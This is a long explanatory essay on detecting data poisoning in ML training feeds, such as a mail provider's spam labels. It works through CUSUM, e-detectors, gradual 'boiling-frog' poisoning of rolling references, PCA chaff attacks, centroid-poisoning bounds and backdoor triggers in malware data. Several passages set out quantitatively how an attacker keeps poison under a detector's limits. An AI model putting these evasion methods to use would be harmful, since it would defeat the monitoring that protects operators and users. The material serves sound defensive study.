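The first false alarm can come long before the average of 465 batches. In a simulation by SigmaXL, another software maker, half of the undisturbed runs had raised a false alarm by batch 255. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) warns that a guarantee on the average alone allows false alarms to bunch at the start. For example, a check that flags the first batch half the time and otherwise waits until batch 929 also averages 465.

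A recent family of tests, known as e-detectors, gives a stronger guarantee without relying on a bell curve. They work like a series of bets. Suppose that 30% of messages are normally spam, and a gambler with one dollar bets that the share has risen. Each spam message multiplies the stake by 4/3, and each legitimate one multiplies it by 6/7. As long as the share stays at 30%, the average multiplier is

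0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share rises to 40%, the stake typically grows tenfold about every 100 messages.

An e-detector starts a new one-dollar bet at every step and adds up the value of all of them. After t steps the gamblers have staked t dollars, so without a change the expected total is at most t. This remains true if they stop at a moment that depends on the data. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches A, the expected total at that moment is at least A, so the average wait must also be at least A. Stopping at step m at the latest gives a second guarantee:

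P(false alarm by step m) ≤ m/A

With one step a day and A = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3%.

Earlier e-detectors needed a description of normal data. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. Its detector computes the total for every candidate version of "normal" in a broad class and takes the smallest, so it raises an alarm only when no single version fits all the data. The provider therefore doesn't need a trusted reference, but the detector can miss poisoning that begins with the first batch, because the poisoned data then looks like an unchanging normal.

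For a shift of d standard deviations, the wait after the change is, to a first approximation and for changes that come late enough,

ln(A) / (d²/2)

Halving the shift makes the wait four times as long and lets twice as much poison through in total. This largely explains the pattern in the CUSUM column above. Saha and Ramdas also prove matching lower bounds under certain conditions, so a better test is unlikely to take this advantage away from a patient attacker. Under the same formula, a provider can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. If it watches 20 metrics, it could make false alarms on each one 20 times rarer, which for a shift of 1 would add only ln(20)/0.5, or about six batches, to the wait.

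An operator can also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, say to 5%. This version puts smaller stakes on later bets so that all the stakes total at most one dollar. As a result, detection takes longer when the attack starts late, and some changes will never be detected.

The main version assumes that clean batches are independent and come from one distribution, although Saha and Ramdas also work out an example with dependent data. If a feed drifts without being poisoned, that assumption fails and the false-alarm guarantee no longer applies. The formula for the wait also assumes that the data settles into a single distribution after the change, but an attacker can vary the amount of poison from batch to batch.

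### The contest in a water plant

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) tested detectors with and without memory against a stealthy attacker. In industrial control systems, a computer reads sensors and operates pumps and valves. The detectors compare each sensor reading with the value predicted by a model of the plant. The researchers call a test without memory "stateless" and one with memory, here CUSUM, "stateful". Most of the earlier work they surveyed used stateless tests.

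One study of attacks on plant control systems assumes a fully informed attacker who always stays below the threshold. The usual measure, the share of attacks detected, would then be zero for every detector. The study instead measures how far an undetected attacker could push the plant in a given time, and compares detectors with the same average time between false alarms.

As in the mail feed, the attacker could shift every reading by the full threshold without triggering the stateless test, but could shift each reading by only k without triggering CUSUM once the running total had reached h.

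Urbina and colleagues ran one experiment in a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, so the inlet stayed open. The controller closes the inlet at 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so an error of 0.3 metres is enough to spill water. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill at a setting that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes, which the researchers considered tolerable.

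CUSUM also did better on recordings from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. It did better in a simulation of a power grid too, except at extremely low thresholds, where false alarms came every two or three seconds.

CUSUM's memory didn't keep the plant safe in every case. In another part of the testbed, the attacker could still make the water acidic enough to damage the filters, given enough time. This took more than five minutes with the best model of the plant and less than three with two simpler ones. An accurate prediction leaves less unexplained variation that could hide an attack. The mail provider gets a similar benefit from correcting for weekends before it computes x.

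Predicting from several related signals also restricted the attacker more than predicting from one, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the signals.

### From water levels to training data

The arithmetic of the allowance is the same for a water level and a share of spam, but the harm is different. In the tank, the attacker wants to change the level itself, so limiting the total deviation also limits the damage. The mail provider watches the share of spam only because it may reveal poison. An attacker can add 100 poisoned messages marked "spam" together with 233 ordinary newsletters correctly marked "legitimate". The share stays at 30%, so x doesn't change and the running total doesn't grow, but the filter still learns from the 100 poisoned messages.

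Urbina and colleagues describe a similar weakness in industrial plants. An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can make every reading match its prediction while driving the plant into an unsafe state. In the mail feed, the newsletters make the batch 3.3% larger, so a running total of records could help. The attacker would then have to find out about that check too, but it would work only if daily mail volume were steady enough for a few hundred extra messages to stand out.

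The provider also can't use a physical law to predict tomorrow's mail. The water level depends on the flow in and out of the tank, and that relation stays the same from month to month, but the normal share of spam changes. The provider has less data as well. The plant's model takes one step per second, so 170 minutes between false alarms covers about 10,000 steps. A feed with one batch a day takes 28 years to produce that many batches.

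Noise from other senders helps the provider. Urbina and colleagues found it harder to attack a pump without detection than to falsify a sensor, because the result of operating a pump also depends on other influences. Similarly, someone who adds records to a mail feed can't know in advance how much spam everybody else will report that day, so they have to stay well below the allowance to be reasonably sure of avoiding an alarm.

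A late alarm is also more useful to the provider than to the waterworks, which can't recover spilled water. If the provider has kept its old batches, it can retrain the filter without those that arrived since the total was last at zero, allowing some margin because that point only roughly marks when the deviations began.

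## Whether an attacker can move the reference

CUSUM limits how far an attacker can push a metric because it compares every batch with a frozen average. A detector with a rolling reference compares each batch with the ones it accepted before. If an attacker gets a slightly unusual batch accepted, that batch becomes part of the reference, and a more unusual one can pass later. Security researchers call this gradual poisoning or a boiling-frog attack.

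### A ramp that never breaks the seven-day limit

Suppose an attacker who faces the seven-day limit, with its width of three standard deviations, raises a metric by the same amount v every day. Ignoring noise, its value on day t is

Q(t) = a + v·t

The previous seven values lie v, 2v, 3v and so on up to 7v below today's, so their mean is 4v below it. They differ from this mean by 3v, 2v, v, 0, v, 2v and 3v, and the squares of these differences add up to 28v². Dividing by seven gives a variance of 4v² and a standard deviation of 2v. Today's score, the number of standard deviations between today's value and the mean, is therefore

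4v / 2v = 2

If the share of spam rises steadily, the score is 2 whether the rise is a tenth of a point a day or three points a day, so a limit of 3 never raises an alarm. A steeper rise puts today's value further above the past week's mean, but it also increases the spread of that week's values in the same proportion.

A longer window makes the check slightly more lenient. For a window of w days, the score on a ramp is √(3(w + 1)/(w − 1)), which is 2 for seven days and 1.80 for 28. With the seven-day window, lowering the limit to 1.9 would catch the ramp but also flag about 15% of harmless days, or 55 a year.

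The calculation assumes that the past week already lies on the ramp. The start of the ramp is easier to catch, because the past week is still flat and its standard deviation reflects only ordinary noise, which in the mail feed is half a percentage point after a correction for weekends. If an attacker starts with a rise of 2 points, the batch is four standard deviations above the mean and the provider holds it. With a rise of 1 point a day, the score on a typical run peaks at 3.04 on the second day, just enough for an alarm. At half a point a day, it peaks at about 2.1 and then settles at 1.8. Noise can raise or lower the score by about 1, so even a cautious start carries some risk of detection.

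Once the ramp is under way, the attacker can speed up because the check's learned limit has widened. If the deviation from normal grows by 30% a day, the score in a noise-free feed never exceeds 2.94. At that rate, a deviation of half a point on the first day grows to almost 20 points on the fifteenth.

The attacker still has to supply the records. Raising the share of spam from 30% to 40% takes 1,667 messages marked "spam" on top of the usual 10,000. On the first day, the check would have accepted only about 220 of them. If the attacker raises the share by half a percentage point a day, the check accepts all 1,667 after twenty days, and the spam filter trains on them.

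### Comparing each batch with the one before

A hand-set limit has the same weakness if its reference moves. If TensorFlow's limit of 0.01 is applied to the change from yesterday's batch, a share can rise by one percentage point a day for 30 days, from 30% to 60%, without exceeding the limit. If the reference were frozen, the provider would hold the second batch under the same limit.

The provider couldn't use such a tight limit on the mail feed anyway. The difference between two ordinary days has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so it would exceed one point on 16% of days. Widening the limit to avoid these false alarms would let the attacker ramp up faster.

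The program in *Auto-Validate by-History* applies differencing to metrics that grow, which can hide a trend completely because a ramp of half a point a day becomes a constant 0.5. If the attacker has kept up the ramp throughout the 30 runs from which the program learns its limits, a daily rise of half a point will fall within those limits, and in a noise-free feed the check would raise an alarm on the day the attack stopped.

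Comparing each day with the same weekday a week earlier doesn't prevent this either. The limit for that comparison was 2.1 points in the mail feed, so an attacker can add 0.3 points a day from the start without exceeding it. An engineer who reads the learned rule has a better chance of catching the attack, because the rule includes the expected rise and the engineer can ask whether spam is really growing that fast.

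### Gradual poisoning on a backbone network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated such attacks on a detector of unusual traffic in Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which measurements vary most. It treated traffic that followed the top four directions as normal and raised an alarm when too much traffic departed from them.

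The attacker in this experiment wanted to flood one route through the network the following week. To prepare, the attacker used a compromised node to send extra, strongly fluctuating traffic, which the researchers called chaff, along that route. The chaff increased the variance on the route and pulled PCA's directions towards it. After retraining, the detector classified much of the later flood as normal variation.

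On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that added 4% to the average traffic on the route's links doubled this rate, and chaff that added 10% raised it to 24%. The attack worked better if the attacker sent more chaff when the route was already busy. Increasing the traffic by 5% each week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that gradual attacks need much less chaff than short ones and take only moderately longer. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more than four directions didn't protect the detector.

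These attacks widened the range of normal values, which doesn't require a trend. In the mail feed, an attacker could push the share of spam one point above its usual level one day and one point below it the next. The mean would hardly change, but the standard deviation would rise to about one point. A jump of three points would then fall within the seven-day limit.

The group proposed robust statistics as a remedy, since a minority of extreme values can't distort them. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tests three poisoning schemes and presents a defence, also called ANTIDOTE, for the same kind of PCA detector.

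Robust estimates can keep one extreme day from loosening the limit. Suppose the mail feed's daily spam share over a week is 29.6%, 29.8%, 30%, 30%, 30.2%, 30.4% and 36%. The mean is 30.9% and the standard deviation is 2.1 points, so a limit of three standard deviations accepts anything up to about 37%. The median, or middle value, is 30%. The median distance from it is 0.2 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 points under a bell curve. A limit set three of these standard deviations above the median would accept at most 30.9%, and the day at 36% would not affect it.

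On a ramp, however, the robust version is even less likely to raise an alarm than the ordinary one. The median of the past seven days is again 4v below today's value, and the median distance from it is 2v, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3v. The score is therefore 1.35, down from 2 with the ordinary version. Robust estimates help when a few values are far from a mostly clean reference, but on a ramp each day is close to its neighbours and most of the window has already moved.

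### How far a learned centre can travel

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how much poison an attacker needs to move a learned reference. Their detector represents each record as a point and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius r of the centre, which is the average of past points. Each accepted point updates the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular harmful point outside the radius.

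The best strategy is to place every poisoned point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Let n be the number of points in the original reference, i the number of poisoned points, and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If the detector remembers everything, each new point has less influence than the last, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If it remembers only n points and forgets one whenever it accepts another, each poisoned point moves the centre by r/n, so

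D = i/n

With a reference of 1,000 points, an attacker who controls all new data needs at least this many:

| Detector's memory | To move 1 radius | To move 3 radii | To move 5 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past points | 1,718 | 19,086 | 147,413 |
| 1,000 points | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

If the detector never discards old data, an attacker needs an extremely large amount of poisoned data to move the reference far, but the detector also can't follow honest drift. After a few years, a new month of mail would hardly change the average.

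Kloft and Laskov also compared several rules for choosing which point to forget. In simulations, the attack progressed at a constant rate even under the rule that seems safest, which drops the stored point most similar to the new one to keep the reference varied. With many features per record, the attack progressed faster under this rule than under the simple rule in the table.

The result changes if honest users supply most of the data. Suppose a share ν of new points comes from the attacker. Each poisoned point lies one radius ahead of the centre and pulls it forward by r/n. Honest points lie, on average, at the original centre, so each pulls it back by D·r/n. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)·D, which gives a final displacement of

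D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

This limit assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. As the centre moves, some honest points may fall outside the radius, and rejecting them would leave the attacker with a larger share of the accepted data. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the false-alarm rate exceeds a chosen value α, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state. The bound then becomes

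D ≤ (ν + α·(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)·(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, hardly more than before. The operator needs enough data to estimate the false-alarm rate, so the researchers suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, before using it for updates.

They tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. With full control of the new data, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the 250 requests in the reference. With limited control, the attacker needed between about 5% and 15% of all traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula predicted a threshold of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

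These shares are low because the harmful requests were close to the accepted region, between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside it. A target one radius outside would require half of all traffic. The bound assumes that honest data keeps the same average, so it doesn't apply to a feed that is drifting in the attacker's direction.

This analysis keeps the radius fixed. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that engineers usually set and adjust it by hand, and that learning it from the data would let an attacker poison the radius too. The seven-day limit has this problem. Its width is learned from the data, so each day's progress lets the attacker take larger steps, whereas a fixed width would let the attacker move the reference at a constant rate.

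### A more complicated detector

An attacker may find it harder to move a reference that describes the relationships among many signals. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, can learn such a reference. After training on normal readings from a water plant, it can reconstruct familiar combinations of level, flow and pump settings, but makes larger errors on unusual ones. The detector raises an alarm if the error stays above a threshold.

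In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison an autoencoder-based detector that was regularly retrained on new readings from industrial equipment. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings, but the detector learned only from readings that hadn't set off an alarm. At the time, this restriction seemed to offer good protection.

One of their two methods formalises the boiling-frog attack. The attacker knows the normal readings and the false ones they want the detector to eventually accept, and tries readings halfway between them. If these would set off an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise, the attacker adds them to the training data, waits for the detector to retrain, and continues from there. The other method uses the network's gradients to calculate which readings will change the network most in the direction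 the attacker wants.

Both methods worked on some artificial signals. But on data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research, neither could poison the detector for any of the ten relevant attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that neural detectors of physical processes are harder to poison than systems that classify images or malware.

A follow-up, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), reversed this result for most of the attacks it tested. It used the same two methods to try to hide seven attacks on SWaT, giving the detector sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. The step-by-step method hid six of the attacks at every sequence length and the seventh only at the shortest. It needed 1 to 39 poisoned samples, each a whole stretch of readings. The gradient method hid four attacks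 at every length.

The difference may come from the data. An attacker would know the true readings during an attack, but the public recordings contain only the falsified ones for that period. Kravchik and colleagues could not reconstruct the true readings precisely enough to avoid distorting the experiment, so they applied the same falsifications to clean recordings. Each test also covered only three or four of the 51 signals the plant records, and a model of all 51 might be harder to deceive.

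In tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any target. The main exception arose because the network's output couldn't leave a fixed range of −1 to 1. The normal data lay between −0.5 and 0.5. In practice, long attacks are also risky because ordinary drift can undo the poison and a human operator may notice.

An autoencoder can slow gradual poisoning, but the 2020 result is no longer good evidence that it prevents such poisoning. Most of the longer sequences required more poisoned samples, so a detector that examines more past data at once may at least give an operator more time.

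### A filter that learns from poisoned data

The clearest comparison between a protected and an unprotected reference comes from Steinhardt and colleagues. They tested a combination of the centroid-distance and slab filters, once as a fixed defence and once as a data-dependent one. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average records of two classes. A record x with label y passes if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

and

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

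The second expression measures position along the line joining the two class averages. The fixed version used the true averages, which poisoned data couldn't change, while the data-dependent version used averages calculated from all the data, including the poison.

For the fixed version, the researchers could calculate a limit on the harm from any possible attack. Let F be the set of records that the filter accepts, ℓ(θ; x, y) the loss of a model θ on one record, and L(θ) its average loss on the n clean records. The attacker adds εn records from F, and the operator trains the model with the smallest total loss. The resulting loss on new data is then, approximately, at most

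min over θ of [ L(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

To see why, take any model θ. No poisoned record can have a higher loss than the worst record in F, so θ's total loss, divided by n, is at most the expression in brackets. The operator's chosen model has a total loss no higher than θ's. Its loss on the clean records alone is no higher than its total loss, because no record has a negative loss. Clean training records should resemble the new ones, so the loss on both will be similar.

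Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and at most 0.2 on any record in F. With ε = 30%, the limit is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The researchers used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified record, so an average loss of 0.08 means an error rate of at most 8%.

The calculation requires the filter to remove few clean records that matter to the model. It also applies only to models with a convex loss, such as linear classifiers, and so doesn't cover neural networks. For two sets of images, it gave these results with 30% poison:

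| Error rate | Handwritten ones and sevens | Dogs and fish |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed filter, highest possible according to the calculation | 7% | 10% |
| Fixed filter, worst attack tried | 4% | 4% |
| Filter learned from the poisoned data, attack tried | 40% | 22% |

The 7% is an upper limit for all attacks and the 40% is what one actual attack achieved, so a stronger attack could only widen the gap between the two versions of the filter.

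The attack on the learned filter placed almost all its poisoned records in one spot. This shifted the average of one class and rotated the line along which the filter measured distance. The filter then accepted records it would have rejected before the attack.

To do this, the attacker needed to add about 3,900 poisoned images to the handwritten digits, or 30% of the 13,007 training images. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee that even the learned filter would keep the damage small on both sets of images. If an attacker can fill only 1% of a mail provider's batch, the provider would probably gain much less from a fixed filter than these figures suggest.

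No operator has the true class averages that the fixed filter used. The closest substitute is a frozen reference calculated from inspected data, which contains sampling error and goes out of date. The learned filter calculated its averages from the same batch it was filtering, unlike a rolling reference, which uses earlier batches. With a rolling reference, today's poison can affect only the filtering of later batches, but an attacker can still move the reference gradually by adding a little poison every day.

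A fixed filter can fail even when it uses the true averages. On a collection of 25,000 film reviews, 3% poison raised a classifier's error from 12% to 23% despite such a filter. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, so the attacker had a lot of freedom to construct misleading records that stayed close to the average. Protecting the reference stops an attacker from enlarging the accepted region, but that region may already have room for enough harmful records to damage the classifier.

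### Ways to protect the reference

An operator can freeze the reference, fix its width, delay its updates, or limit how much any one source contributes. To compare the first three on the mail feed, suppose spam normally makes up 30% of the mail, the attacker controls the daily spam share exactly, and there is no noise. The table gives the highest spam share that each check could accept on day 30 of an attack.

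| Accepted range for today's share | Highest share on day 30 |
|---|---|
| Within 3 learned standard deviations of the last seven days' mean | as high as the attacker can supply |
| Within 1 point of yesterday | 60% |
| Within 1.5 points of the last seven days' mean | 42% |
| Within 1.5 points of a seven-day mean that leaves out the latest seven days | 34.7% |
| Within 1.5 points of a frozen average | 31.5% |

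Fixing the width alone makes a large difference. If a value rises steadily by v points a day, today's value is 4v above the mean of the previous seven days, so a width of 1.5 points allows a rise of at most 0.375 points a day.

A delay keeps newly accepted batches out of the reference at first. If the reference leaves out the latest seven days, its mean lags another seven days behind. On a ramp that rises v points a day, today's value is then 11v above that mean, and the steepest slope that can pass drops to 0.14 points a day.

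With a learned width, the same seven-day delay raises the score on a noise-free ramp from 2 to 5.5, because the delay leaves the standard deviation at 2v. Even a three-day delay would raise it to 3.5, enough for an alarm. But in a feed with ordinary noise, a rise of about 0.15 points a day could stay below the limit even with the seven-day delay, adding 4.5 points in a month. An attacker could also alternate between high and low values to widen the limit, so combining a delay with a fixed width is safer.

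When legitimate drift is slow, the delay leaves the reference only slightly out of date. If spam grows by half a point a month, it rises by only 0.18 points in 11 days. The delay also gives people time to report mistakes before a poisoned batch can affect the reference. However, the model still learns from a poisoned batch immediately unless the operator delays training too.

A frozen average gives the tightest limit but has to be replaced regularly. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two recordings made at different times on the same industrial testbed. The process had drifted so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one.

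How the operator chooses a new reference matters as much as how often they replace it. If the mail provider recalculates its average every month from the previous month's accepted batches, without inspecting them, an attacker can move it by up to 1.5 points each time, or 18 points in a year. The reference is then effectively no longer frozen, although it still moves much more slowly than the ramps above.

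Inspection can take fairly little work if reviewers can recognise the poison. If 1% of the records have wrong labels, a random sample of 300 contains at least one 95% of the time. The provider can also compare each new average with all the earlier ones, not just the latest. An engineer who sees a rise of 1.5 points in each of six consecutive months has reason to investigate, even though every replacement was within the limit.

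Caps on each source limit what the attacker can supply, so they help even when the reference moves. If poisoned records make up at most 5% of a batch, they can raise the share of spam from 30% to at most 33.5%, whichever check in the table the provider uses. With a limit of one report per account per day, an attacker would need 1,667 accounts to reach 40%.

Kloft and Laskov similarly argue that supplying even a few per cent of the requests to a popular website may cost more than the attack is worth. This protection is weaker where accounts are free, although a cap on new accounts as a group would help against an attacker who hasn't opened accounts in advance.

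All these protections can also block genuine changes. Suppose a large company joins the mail service and the share of spam drops by 4 points overnight. A check that learns only from accepted batches will hold the next day's mail and every batch after it. Its reference will stay at the old level until an engineer decides the change is genuine.

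## Telling poisoning from drift, and combining the checks

An engineer deciding whether a change is genuine usually starts from an alarm, and most alarms are false. Suppose the mail provider's records grow to 200 independent columns and the provider tests each one at the 5% level every night. A clean batch then raises 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on average. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.0035%, so a night without one would come about once in 78 years. If the columns tend to move together, the average is still ten, but the alarms cluster on fewer nights.

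The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With each column tested at 0.025%, at most 5% of clean batches raise any alarm. But this loosens the limit on each column. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two batches of 10,000 records, the critical value rises from 0.019 to 0.030. Poison can't move this distance by more than its share of the batch. Ignoring sampling noise, an attacker can therefore replace 300 records without raising an alarm, up from about 190.

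### One real alarm in twelve

Even a good check raises mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose one batch in 1,000 is poisoned, and a check flags 90% of the poisoned batches and 1% of the others. In 100,000 batches, it flags 90 of the 100 poisoned ones and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. The same result in odds is

odds after = odds before × P(alarm | poison) / P(alarm | no poison) = 1/999 × 0.90/0.01 = 0.09

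The alarm has raised the probability of poisoning from 0.1% to 8%, which justifies investigating the batch but not discarding it. Some of the 92% of flagged batches that aren't poisoned may still contain faults or drift that the engineer wants to know about. At one batch a day, though, these rates produce about ten false alarms and one real one in under three years, and an engineer who has closed ten alarms as harmless may well close the real one too.

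For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% with no loss of detection. Wider limits can't achieve this, because they also let more poison through. Suppose the provider watches 200 metrics and holds a batch if any of them is more than 3 standard deviations from its average. If the metrics follow bell curves, this rule causes about 197 false alarms a year. A limit of 4 would reduce them to fewer than five, but it would also let an attacker add 294 messages marked "spam" to a day's mail instead of 219, or 2,250 more in a month.

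The provider might accept that exchange if the values followed a bell curve. But outages and holidays produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve predicts, so the limits would have to be even wider to save the staff as much work. If the staff silence an alarm altogether, as Meta's engineers did, the attacker no longer has to stay within any limit.

An attacker can also cause alarms on purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that where experts can label only a few records, poisoned records that look new and informative use up their time. That time and money are lost even if the experts recognise every poisoned record as fake.

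### Two histories, one batch

Suppose 270 of a day's 300 parcel notices are labeled "spam", when 30 would be normal. Fraudsters may have sent copies of the courier's notices, which recipients correctly marked as spam. Or the notices may be real, and an attacker's accounts marked them as spam so that the filter would start blocking the courier. The records could be identical in both cases, and then any check that uses only the records must give the same answer for both.

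The odds formula leads to the same conclusion. If an attacker can imitate a kind of honest drift exactly, the check raises an alarm equally often for the drift and for the poison. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the alarm doesn't change the odds of poison versus drift. Many attackers are too careless to imitate drift this well, so statistics often help in practice, but relying on them requires an assumption about how the attacker behaves.

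*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar result for backdoors. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Their own method for removing backdoors assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, which might not be true of an odd phrase in 50 messages.

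The engineer needs to know whether the labels are true, not whether someone had hostile intent, because drift can be hostile too. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, calls drift in that field "partly adversarial" because attackers change their methods to escape detection. Spammers also change their methods, and a filter should learn from their new messages as long as the labels are correct. In the example, the fraudsters' notices belong in the training data, but not the attacker's labels on the real notices.

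### A detector meant to ignore poisoned change

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a detector that follows real drift but ignores poison. As in Lu and colleagues' work, an alarm makes the model adapt to the new data, so an attacker may want to trigger one while the real data is stable. When the real data does change, poison that contradicts the new data can slow or prevent the model's adaptation.

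Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. An instance-based attack scatters individually corrupted records, such as ones with changed labels, through the stream. They expect it to hinder adaptation without causing a false drift alarm. In a concept-based attack, the poisoned records form a coherent group, such as a plausible new kind of message. Outlier filters are likely to miss such a group, which can cause false alarms and also stop the model from following real drift.

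Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and rebuild them. For a record with features xᵢ and a label coded as yₖ, the error of the rebuilt version, marked with a tilde, is

R = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² ]

The program averages this error over groups of 25 to 100 records and fits a line to the recent averages to find their trend. It then tests whether the previous trend helps predict the next one. If it doesn't, the detector reports drift.

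The network keeps learning from the stream, so poisoned data could change what it learns as normal. Two additions are meant to prevent this. One reduces the influence that records with extreme losses have on training. The other gives every input a gate and a model of random noise, so the network can switch off inputs that look corrupted.

The researchers compared the detector with five others on 12 streams, half of them artificial, with 1 million to 9.6 million records each. For the instance-based attack, they gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 records. They paired every detector with the same type of classifier and judged each detector by how accurate its classifier remained.

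The new detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks. Under concept-based attacks, the classifiers that relied on the other detectors eventually did worse than random guessing. The new detector also kept its lead when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels. Without its two additions, the gates and the reduced influence of extreme records, it did only slightly better than its rivals. Reducing the influence of extreme records helped more against scattered wrong labels, and the gates helped more against coherent groups.

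The size of the advantage is hard to judge. Korycki and Krawczyk define their robustness score as the share of accuracy that a classifier loses under attack, yet they treat the highest scores as the best. Their formula also averages over the five attack strengths twice, so no score should exceed 0.2, but the published scores reach 0.95. The scores make more sense as the share of accuracy kept. On that reading, the new detector's classifier kept 60% to 90% of its accuracy under concept-based attacks, and the others kept 17% to 74%.

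The attacks were also weaker than the word "adversarial" suggests. Random wrong labels resemble careless users' mistakes, and the groups came from standard data generators. Nobody designed either attack to evade this detector, although the paper presents the results as proof that it can handle attacks crafted by a malicious party. Koh and colleagues' filters also looked strong until someone designed attacks to evade them.

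The detector's main assumption is that poison is a small and perhaps periodic part of the stream, while real drift becomes more and more common. Even 100 groups of 250 records make up only 2.5% of a stream of a million. But the fraudulent parcel notices are also a small, coherent group, at 2.7% of the day's mail, so a detector that ignores groups of that size could ignore a real fraud. The experiments measured only the classifier's overall accuracy, so they can't show how often this happened.

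### Later work on poison and drift

Recent studies have not removed the need for such assumptions. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) filters out outliers, then checks the remaining data for drift. This kept drift detection accurate even with many outliers, but those outliers were noise, and a coherent group of poisoned records need not contain any outliers. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) warns that most standard defences assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned, which makes them unsuitable for models that learn one task after another.

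Counting drift alarms isn't a reliable way to tell poisoning from drift either. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, the number of alarms under poisoning varied considerably with the classifier, the type of attack and the amount of poison, so an operator couldn't infer the amount of poison from the number of alarms.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied an attacker who has to get malware past two models. One classifies files as malware or harmless. The other picks the 500 files in a month's intake that have drifted most from the training data, and an analyst inspects them. In one of the two datasets, the month's intake was 6,212 files. The attacker added a trigger to harmless files, which kept their correct labels and entered the training data of both models. The attack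 succeeded only if malware with the same trigger was classified as harmless and also stayed out of the analyst's 500.

On that dataset, 100 poisoned files were enough to get 87% to 100% of the malware past the classifier alone. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful against the two models together. One of the drift detectors uses an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct every training file. As similar poisoned files accumulated near the centre of the harmless class, the network had too little room there to separate them, so it moved files with the trigger further out, where they looked more drifted. In one setting, their average distance from the centre doubled when the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000.

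This supports combining checks that work differently, because one may catch a dose that evades the other. However, the effect was weaker or absent with a larger autoencoder. The attacker also designed each trigger against a copy of only one of the two models, so a trigger designed to deceive both might work better.

### Evidence from outside the batch

The records alone can't settle whether a change is genuine, so the engineer has to look elsewhere, starting with where the data came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends a signed ledger that records the data's origins and every change to it, with entries that nobody can delete. With such a ledger, the mail provider might find that domain ages jumped an hour after someone updated the lookup service, or that most of the unusual labels came from accounts opened last week.

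Suppose new accounts supply most of the unusual labels in 60% of poisoning attacks but in only 2% of other alarms. Finding this pattern multiplies the odds of poisoning by 30, from 0.09 to 2.7, which raises the probability from 8% to 73%. A signature is weaker evidence because it proves only that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, and a record with a false label can still have a valid signature.

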